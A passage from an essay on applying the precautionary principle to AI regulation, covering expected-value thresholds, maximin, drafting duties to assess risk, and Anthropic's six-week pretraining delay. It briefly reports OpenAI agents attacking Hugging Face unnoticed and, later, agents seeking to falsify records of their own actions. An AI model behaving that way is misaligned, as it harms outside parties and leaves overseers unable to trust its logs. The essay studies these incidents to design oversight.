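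The point about identifying dangerous research is a weaker objection to testing finished models, since a regulator can require tests without predicting which research will turn out badly. A subsidy is itself a protective measure that a government adopts before anyone has proved the harm, so it would count as precaution under Principle 15 if that principle covered AI.

In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (October 2026), a chartered engineer writing under the pseudonym prof serious makes a more moderate case. The engineer accepts safety codes where there is a credible technical basis for expecting a failure, but opposes rules based on conjecture about what a technology might do. One worry in the essay is that uncertainty justifies restrictions, which then limit the experiments needed to reduce that uncertainty. New York's rules for self-driving cars, which Castro and McLaughlin describe,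 fit this pattern. Companies had to test under state police supervision and pay for the escort, and very little testing took place.

The essay also argues that regulation can itself do lasting damage. Engineers design products around a rule, other products come to depend on them, and repealing the rule years later does not undo those design choices. An early restriction may therefore be hard to reverse, just as its supporters fear the technology will be.

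Instead, prof serious proposes an observatory with access to data on how people use a technology, reports of incidents and near misses, and enough experts to interpret them. It would have a direct route to authorities that can quickly restrict a use or order changes to a system. The proposal is closer to precaution than its criticism of speculative rules suggests, because authorities could act on test results and near misses before anyone suffers harm, and uncertain harm would be enough to justify requiring companies to hand over their data.

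### Why Principle 15 does not forbid both options

Sunstein's charge of paralysis does not apply to Principle 15, which only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Suppose officials are unsure whether a new model would help terrorists, and equally unsure whether patients would die if it were delayed. If Principle 15 covered harm to people, officials couldn't cite uncertainty as a reason to put off testing the model or helping the patients. They could follow the principle in both cases and still release the model, test it or withhold it.

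Principle 15 avoids the contradiction, but as a result it does not determine which option to take. Its requirement that measures be cost-effective would favour three months of testing over a year if both found the same number of dangerous flaws, but it would not settle whether to test at all. For weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as this one, Sunstein sees the remaining task as matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify only more research, stronger evidence a duty to disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence a restriction.

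Extending the standard to people makes the difficulty worse. In many environmental disputes, one option risks "serious or irreversible damage" and the other only costs money. There are exceptions, such as a wind farm that limits climate change but threatens rare plants. With AI, the standard would cover both the people a model might harm and the people it might save, and either group could suffer permanent losses.

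### A year of testing in numbers

Suppose a company has finished a powerful model, and releasing it carries some chance, *p*, of a permanent loss of 10,000 units, where the units are invented for this example. A year of testing would halve that chance by finding and fixing half of the flaws that could cause the loss. The delay would cause a loss of 8 units because people would go without the model for a year.

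If the company releases the model now, the expected loss is 10,000 × *p*. If it tests first, the expected loss is 5,000 × *p* + 8. Testing therefore has the lower expected loss when *p* is greater than 8/5,000, which is 0.16%, or one chance in 625.

The table adds a third option, never releasing the model, on the assumption that people would then lose 200 units of benefit.

| Chance of the permanent loss | Release now | Test for a year, then release | Never release |
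|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5 | 10.5 | 200 |
| 0.16% | 16 | 16 | 200 |
| 1% | 100 | 58 | 200 |
| 5% | 500 | 258 | 200 |
| Worst outcome, whatever the chance | 10,000 | 10,008 | 200 |

The company can use these figures without knowing the exact chance. If credible estimates run from 0.5% to 3%, testing is the best of the three options across the whole range. If they run from 0.01% to 1%, the company can't tell whether testing is worth its cost, and it would make sense to spend something on narrowing the range.

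The threshold falls as the possible loss grows, so "improbable" is a poor answer to a warning about a very large loss. If the loss were 100,000 units instead of 10,000, testing would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.016%. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) complains that well-qualified commentators on AI forget a rule familiar from aviation: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. McGinnis relies partly on the claim that existential risks from AI are neither imminent nor probable, but an improbable risk can still be far above such a threshold.

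McGinnis's point about foreign rivals is stronger here. If another country's developers would soon release a similar model without testing it, a year's delay at home would prevent less of the danger. If the delay lowered the overall chance of disaster by a tenth instead of a half, testing would save only 1,000 × *p*, and the threshold would rise to 0.8%.

Expected value is also a poor guide when the possible loss is enormous, because the result can depend on probabilities too small for anyone to estimate. If extinction meant the deaths of all 8 billion people, a test that halved the chance of extinction but led to eight deaths would save lives on average if that chance exceeded one in 500 million. An opponent could reply that the delay itself has a one in 500 million chance of causing extinction, perhaps because the model would have helped to stop a pandemic. Precaution would then count against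 both options, which is the paralysis Sunstein describes. An evidence floor, such as the EU courts' bar on hypothetical risk, is useful because it excludes both claims until somebody can support one of them.

### Choosing the least bad worst case

Some supporters of precaution avoid probabilities altogether by using maximin, a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, recommends maximin for AI. The article argues that when costs and benefits are uncertain, regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, and that regulators should not wait until they can quantify those costs and benefits.

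People who reason this way usually compare the 10,000 units that release might lose with the loss of 8 from testing, and choose testing. They would make the same choice whether the chance of disaster was one in ten or one in a billion, so the 0.16% threshold doesn't affect their decision. The word "meaningful" in the *Lawfare* article makes probability relevant again, but doesn't specify how large the chance must be.

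The usual comparison is also mistaken, because testing only halves the chance of disaster. In the worst case, the company spends the 8 units on testing and the disaster happens anyway, for a total of 10,008. That is 8 units worse than the worst case of immediate release, so maximin, strictly applied, ranks immediate release above testing. If the company can also withhold the model for good, maximin ranks that above both, even when the danger is negligible. Maximin is therefore a poor argument for testing, which lowers a risk without removing it.

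In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits the rule to cases where it makes more sense, using conditions adapted from John Rawls's theory of justice. The rule applies only when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option secures, and face unacceptable outcomes if they choose otherwise. Gardiner also requires these outcomes to be realistic, so that people cannot invoke just any disaster they can imagine.

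Extinction is unacceptable, and nobody has a reliable estimate of its probability. It is harder to say whether people should care little about the gains. That condition is plausible if the model would mostly write better advertisements, but a patient waiting for a new antibiotic would reject it. If withholding AI might allow a catastrophe, such as a pandemic that AI could have stopped, no option secures an acceptable minimum and Gardiner's conditions do not hold. Gardiner answers Sunstein by applying the precautionary principle to fewer cases, and these may not include the most contested decisions about AI.

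### Precautions that pass their own test

Daniel Steel, another philosopher, answers the charge of incoherence more directly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He requires that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution not also rule it out. To check this, a regulator has to state how much harm and how much evidence call for action, then apply the same standard to the proposed precaution.

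Suppose the regulator's version is "prevent any activity that could, by a scientifically plausible mechanism, cause a loss of more than 1,000 units". This rule prohibits releasing the model. It allows a year of testing, because the delay causes a loss of only 8, so the regulator can require the test without contradicting itself. The rule might prohibit a fifty-year ban on all advanced AI, if going without the technology could plausibly cause a loss of more than 1,000. Where the rule allows several precautions, Steel prefers the one that causes the smallest loss.

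A low harm threshold brings the paralysis back. If the 8 units are the lives of patients who needed the model that year, that loss is irreversible too, so both release and delay meet a trigger that covers any "serious or irreversible" loss. The trigger can't rank the two options because it depends only on the kind of loss, and an irreversible loss of 8 qualifies as fully as an irreversible loss of 10,000. Ranking them requires comparing the sizes and probabilities of the losses, and if the figures already reflect that both losses are permanent, that comparison gives 0.16% again.

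Although the patients' deaths are irreversible, the options still differ because the company can reverse a decision to wait but cannot undo the publication of the model's weights. Waiting therefore has option value if the company is likely to learn something during the year.

Sunstein reached a similar position in *Laws of Fear*, which replaces the general principle with a narrower "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the gravest risks and relies on attention to costs and benefits for others. His *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives three reasons for taking precautions against worst cases: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians put off measures whose costs fall now and whose benefits arrive much later, and a danger with known odds differs from one whose odds nobody can estimate.

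These reasons do not all support the same method. Correcting the mistake about expected value means doing the calculation properly, which in the example supports testing only above a probability of 0.16%. Where nobody can estimate the odds, the case for something like maximin is stronger. The argument about political delay is the most disputable for AI. In the example, a company and its customers bear the 8 units this year, while nobody may ever learn that the test prevented a disaster, so officials have reason to do too little. A counterargument is that the losses from regulation can also be invisible, since nobody campaigns for products that companies never developed.

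Sunstein's objection keeps some force under all these rules. It defeats a principle that forbids every plausible risk, and it obliges supporters of precaution to count the losses from delay. But a rule limited to catastrophes survives the objection, as long as the precaution could not plausibly cause a catastrophe itself. Castro and McLaughlin concede this when they accept precaution for nuclear power.

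### When fast reaction is a real alternative

Watching closely and reacting fast can be better than testing first. In the same example, suppose the company releases the model at once and an observatory monitors it at a cost of 1 unit. If the authorities could stop half of all disasters before the loss became permanent, the expected loss would be 5,000 × *p* + 1. That is 7 units better than testing, whatever the chance of disaster, because people get the model a year earlier.

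A government could require both testing and monitoring. If monitoring also stopped half of the disasters that testing had missed, the expected loss would be 2,500 × *p* + 9. Adding the year of testing to the monitoring would then be worthwhile if *p* were above 0.32%, twice the earlier threshold. Effective monitoring therefore makes testing worthwhile in fewer cases but does not replace it when the danger is large enough.

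These figures assume that someone notices the problem and can stop it before the damage is permanent. Many uses of AI meet these conditions. If software that sorts housing applications starts rejecting everyone with a foreign degree, complaints will accumulate within weeks, and the housing office can switch it off and reopen the files. Waiting for evidence is reasonable in such cases. A long ban on the software could easily do more harm than its errors, although confirmed false alarms about suspected risks seem to have been fairly rare. The office still has to react quickly, because some tenants might lose a home in the meantime.

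Noticing a problem is harder than advocates of fast reaction usually assume. OpenAI did not notice its own agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, and an outside observatory would have been even less likely to see it in time. Under the essay's approach, authorities could also act on a near miss like this one, so regulators with powers already in place could have required changes before the next test.

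Some harms leave even a well-informed regulator too little time to act. An attack on a hospital network may kill patients within hours. Other harms may stay hidden until they are widespread. For example, engineers at hundreds of water companies might copy the same faulty code from a model into their control systems, and the fault might appear only in a severe drought.

Control over the model matters as much as speed. While a developer runs a model on its own computers, it can withdraw access, add a safeguard or restore an earlier version the day it learns of a danger. Once the developer has published the weights, a regulator can do little more than warn hospitals and tell them to repair their software. In the example, if monitoring stopped no disasters, the expected loss would be 10,000 × *p* + 1, and testing first would be better if *p* were above 0.14%.

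## What the legal record suggests for duties to assess AI risk

If a harm could become permanent before anyone can react, a government has reason to make developers assess it beforehand. Lawmakers who write such a duty must decide what "irreversible" means, how much evidence should trigger an assessment and who must collect more. Courts and legislators have faced the same questions over frogs, antibiotics and coal mines. Judges have rarely decided a case on irreversibility, so their rulings are more useful for identifying wordings that cause trouble than for finding ones that work.

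### Six drafting choices

A statute should define irreversible damage by how long repair would take, what it would cost and whether anyone could do it. Justice Preston used similar measures in the Telstra case, and the EU's code of practice does too. Without them, Saddier could classify dead bees as irreversible and global warming as reversible. The statute should also specify whose loss counts, so that an agency can't call an eviction reversible just because it later paid the missing benefit. The objection is that a lawyer can dispute "extraordinary" effort as easily as "irreversible" damage. Lawmakers could instead set a fixed repair time, such as five years. Any figure is arbitrary, but developers would know in advance what they have to assess.

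For restrictions, permanence works better as one factor in seriousness than as a separate trigger. A separate trigger covers the permanent loss of a tiny wood, while France's requirement that damage be both serious and irreversible excludes groundwater that stays undrinkable for years. But other factors can outweigh permanence in a total score, so permanent damage of the worst kind may still receive a low level in Canada's questionnaire. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU code, lists "remediability" beside speed and cascading effects as factors for selecting extra risks to study, but gives it no separate weight. Assessors should therefore rate permanence separately and explain any decision to give a permanent harm the same safeguards as a temporary one of equal size. Permanence alone could be enough to trigger a duty that only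 requires investigation, because a false alarm would lead to some unnecessary research but keep no product off the market.

AI law needs two evidence thresholds. Before restricting a model, a regulator should have scientific support for a specific way in which the harm could happen, as EU judges required for the antibiotics ban. Before ordering an assessment, it should need only "plausible indications", the phrase ITLOS used. If the statute sets no threshold, judges will choose their own, as happened when Justice Pain told officials to assume climatic damage and Justice Dowsett wanted proof of it. A threshold can also reward a developer for not testing, since a company that never tests its model's knowledge of pathogens has no evidence that the model is dangerous. The lower threshold mostly solves this, because a regulator could order the tests based on results from similar models.

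The company that controls a model should have to produce the missing evidence about its risks. Judge Weeramantry made a similar argument about France, which controlled its nuclear test sites. The ICJ rejected a shift in the burden of proof in *Pulp Mills*, but Argentina, the complainant, had plenty of its own data. Outsiders normally have no access to an unreleased model. The company should have to run specified tests and hand over the results, but not prove the model safe.

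Companies have an interest in the answer, however, so someone else must check their work. In a statement published by the Ethics Advice Mechanism, the EU's scientific and ethics advisers want Europe to expand its capacity to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei 2026), proposes laws that would require outside testing and "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Small developers will object to the expense. The EU code allows them simpler ways to comply, which is reasonable for reporting but risky for testing, since a small company can publish a dangerous model as easily as a large one can.

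Every measure needs a review date early enough that officials can still change the decision. At Gelorup, the road authority had nine months to satisfy the minister about replacement habitat, and it might already have cleared the forest by then. According to EPLA (2024), an association of Australian planning lawyers, the community group argued that leaving significant issues for later could make the approval legally unreasonable, but it lost. Under METR's template, a developer reassesses its most capable model on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions. During development, it also runs lighter tests each time "effective compute" (a measure of the computing power behind a model) doubles, so faster progress brings earlier checks.

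A review date does not guarantee a real review. The American warning labels on saccharin lasted 23 years, and some EU governments renewed 120-day emergency permits for pesticides year after year. Requiring fresh reasons for each renewal would help. The statute must also specify what happens to the restriction if the review never takes place. If the restriction lapses, a regulator short of staff may lose it by accident, but if it continues, the regulator has little reason to hurry.

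The last choice is to require written reasons that cover the harm of delay as well as the harm of going ahead. The EU's restrictions on the insecticide fipronil largely failed in court in 2018 because the Commission had not compared the two. New Food's *Bayer assessing legal options after EU court upholds neonicotinoid restrictions* quotes the court's finding that this omission breached the precautionary principle itself. Agence Europe's *General Court stresses principle of precaution to justify restrictions* reports that health and the environment still come before economic interests. A regulator may therefore decide that protecting bees matters more than preserving sales, but it must first find out what the restriction would cost.

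The fipronil case also shows how little a duty to give reasons may achieve. BASF won nearly five years after the Commission adopted the restrictions. According to Agri-Pulse's *European court backs neonicotinoid restrictions*, the ruling had no effect on growers because BASF had by then decided that renewing fipronil's registration as a seed treatment was too expensive. Companies could also use the duty to overwhelm a regulator with claims about speculative losses. The evidence floor should apply to those claims too, so that a claim that AI would lead to a cure needs as much support as a claim that it would enable an attack.

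### Four decisions

These choices lead to six questions:

1. How long would repair take, what would it cost, and could anyone do it?
2. Is the possible harm serious, counting permanence as one factor?
3. Is there enough evidence to require an assessment, and enough to justify a restriction?
4. Who can produce the missing evidence?
5. When is the review, and could anyone still reverse the decision then?
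6. What harm would delay do, and has the decision-maker put it in writing?

The table applies them to four invented cases. In two of them, a developer has a model that may help people make a dangerous pathogen, and wants either to publish its weights or to offer it only through a service that the developer monitors. In another, a large retailer wants software to reject job applications before a recruiter reads them. In the last, a power company wants an AI agent to operate the switches on a regional grid without human approval.

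| Question | Publish the weights | Offer a monitored service | Use the hiring filter | Let the agent run the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repair | Impossible for deaths; nobody can recall the copies | Impossible for deaths, but the developer can withdraw access at once | Cheap until the retailer fills the job | Hours for most blackouts, years for destroyed transformers, impossible for deaths |
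| 2. Seriousness | Very high | Very high, though less likely | Moderate for one applicant, high across thousands | High |
| 3. Evidence | Enough to assess; enough to restrict only if tests show real help with an attack | The same, plus tests of whether users can get round the safeguards | Easy to obtain by comparing rejection rates | Simulations, but little experience of real emergencies |
| 4. Who produces it | The developer, with independent biosecurity experts | The developer, which also has the usage records | The software's seller and the retailer | The power company and the agent's developer |
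| 5. Review | Useful only before publication | Every six months and after any serious incident | After the first few hundred applications | Every three months, if staff can still take over |
| 6. Harm of delay | Outside researchers can't study or adapt the model freely | Patients may wait longer for new treatments | Recruiters spend more time reading applications | Possibly more blackouts and higher bills |
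| Likely response | Withhold until the tests are complete, and longer if they show real help | Release in stages, with monitoring | Allow, with audits and a way to appeal | Begin with advice to staff, then allow limited control |

The first two columns describe the same model, and a death from an attack would be equally permanent in both. The answers differ because the developer keeps control of a monitored service and can act on what it learns, but this advantage depends on the monitoring working. In November 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were not yet good enough. The developer in the table should have to show that its own classifiers would catch most attempts.

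The hardest question is whether the published weights would help an attacker, because researchers can't run the decisive experiment, which would be to ask volunteers to make a pandemic virus. They can test whether untrained people plan laboratory work better with the model than with a search engine, or whether the model helps them succeed more often at harmless procedures that need similar skills. The developer could reply that such tests measure only one step, and that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and a lot of patience.

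That reply is fair, but it shouldn't settle the matter. At Brown Mountain, it was enough that ecologists explained how logging would harm the frogs. A test provides the same kind of explanation if it shows the model helping novices past a step where they usually fail, but not if it only shows that the model can recite a textbook.

The testers should remove the model's safeguards first, since anyone who downloads the weights can try to do the same. They should also test the best models whose weights are already public, because publication adds less danger if people can already get similar help elsewhere. But a developer should not be able to rely on what its rivals are about to publish, because each company could then justify its release by pointing to another company's planned release.

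In the first month, the company can probably switch off the grid agent and put its human controllers back in charge. Three years later, like the tax office that replaced its caseworkers, it may have nobody left who can do the work by hand. A review limited to accidents would miss this, so the company should also have to test whether staff can still run the grid without the agent, perhaps for one day every three months. If they can't, it should reduce the agent's role until they can.

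The reviewers also need records they can trust. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, so the power company should keep its logs on a system the agent can't alter. Even with accurate records, a review comes too late to prevent a mistake that cuts power to half the region in seconds. Only limits built into the equipment could prevent that, such as relays that disconnect an overloaded line whatever the agent does.

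### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic recently took a precaution of its own, although no incident had prompted it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, which is how closely its conduct matches what people intend.

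Better security is worth most before training starts, when there are no weights to steal. A theft would be hard to reverse because Anthropic could not recall the stolen weights.

The delay is provisional. Amodei said Anthropic could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). But Anthropic itself decides whether it is satisfied, and the announcement does not specify what would meet its "higher standard" of alignment and security. An outsider therefore could not tell in January whether the company had ended the delay too soon.

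Amodei also gave reasons, including some that count against delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the top American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six months to a year. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had already written that not building AI would do harm, by depriving people of its benefits or leaving the technology to authoritarian governments. He recalled that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. These reasons cover both sides, as the sixth question requires, but they are not an estimate of the harm this particular delay would cause or prevent.

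The weakest part of Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay is its effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates from its model that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). By that estimate, Anthropic delays pretraining by two to three weeks for each day gained. The gain is probably so small because the company's other research continues during the delay.

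The group expects more from a waiting period before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Amodei wants a law requiring perhaps 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is experimenting with 14. The table gives the group's median estimates, which are very uncertain and assume that the company keeps to the waiting period throughout the rapid progress the group expects.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
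|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic did not, however, say that the delay was meant to postpone dangerous capabilities. The delay will have done some good if the weights are much harder to steal in January than they were in November, even if those capabilities arrive on the same day as they would have without it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. These moves are evidence of effort, but showing that it succeeded would take a result such as a team of hired hackers being able to reach the weights in November and failing in January.

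A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and be using the time for later stages of training, as it would have anyway. Another commenter thought an employee would expose such a trick. Embedded evaluators, with whom Anthropic has begun to work, could answer the question more reliably by comparing the company's earlier schedule with what it did.

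Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks that making them that small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. If Lifland is right, six weeks is far too short, however well Anthropic uses it.

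### Will the assessments become paperwork?

A duty to assess can produce long documents that change nothing, as many environmental impact assessments show. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), about a planned ski resort in a national forest, the US Supreme Court held that the National Environmental Policy Act prohibits uninformed decisions but not unwise ones. Officials could have approved the resort even if it meant losing the whole local mule deer herd, as long as they had studied the effects first.

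Even a successful challenge to an assessment may only make the assessment longer, without changing the decision. In *Gray v Minister for Planning and Others* (2006), Justice Pain of the New South Wales Land and Environment Court faulted the assessment of the Anvil Hill coal mine, but the state government approved the mine the following year.

The studies are also slow and often inaccurate. The White House council that oversees the American law reported in 2020 that a full impact statement took four and a half years on average. An AI developer would replace its model several times in that period. In 1991 the researcher Ralf Buckley compared measurable predictions in Australian assessments with what later happened, and put their average accuracy at 44%. Accuracy was 33% where the damage was worse than predicted.

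This evidence does not show that assessment is useless, since a count of approvals leaves out the projects that developers moved, shrank or dropped because they knew what a study would find. Assessments also have more effect when the law attaches a consequence to them. The EU's Habitats Directive does this, and so did the judge at Brown Mountain, who stopped the logging until VicForests had done its surveys.

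An AI law could likewise bar a developer from releasing a model until it has completed the required tests and reduced any unacceptable risk. The EU code already provides for a full assessment before a model goes on the market. Such a rule needs penalties to be effective. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison of outside monitors at AI companies to bank regulators, arguing that bank regulators have an effect only when the government can impose serious penalties.

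A duty to assess AI risk also needs people who can understand the results. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the EU code recommended enlarging the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff. Regulators can focus on the greatest dangers by asking for less detail about small ones. The code makes the level of detail proportionate to the risk and lets companies reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate. By the same reasoning, the retailer with the hiring filter might need only a few pages and a table of rejection rates.

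Buckley could measure accuracy only where an assessment had made a checkable prediction. The code requires some predictions of this kind, such as estimates of when a company will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now, and a law could require more. For instance, the developer of the monitored service might predict that its safeguards would miss fewer than one dangerous request in 10,000 during the first six months. If independent testers then found that the safeguards missed one in 200, the regulator would have good reason to distrust the developer's next assessment.
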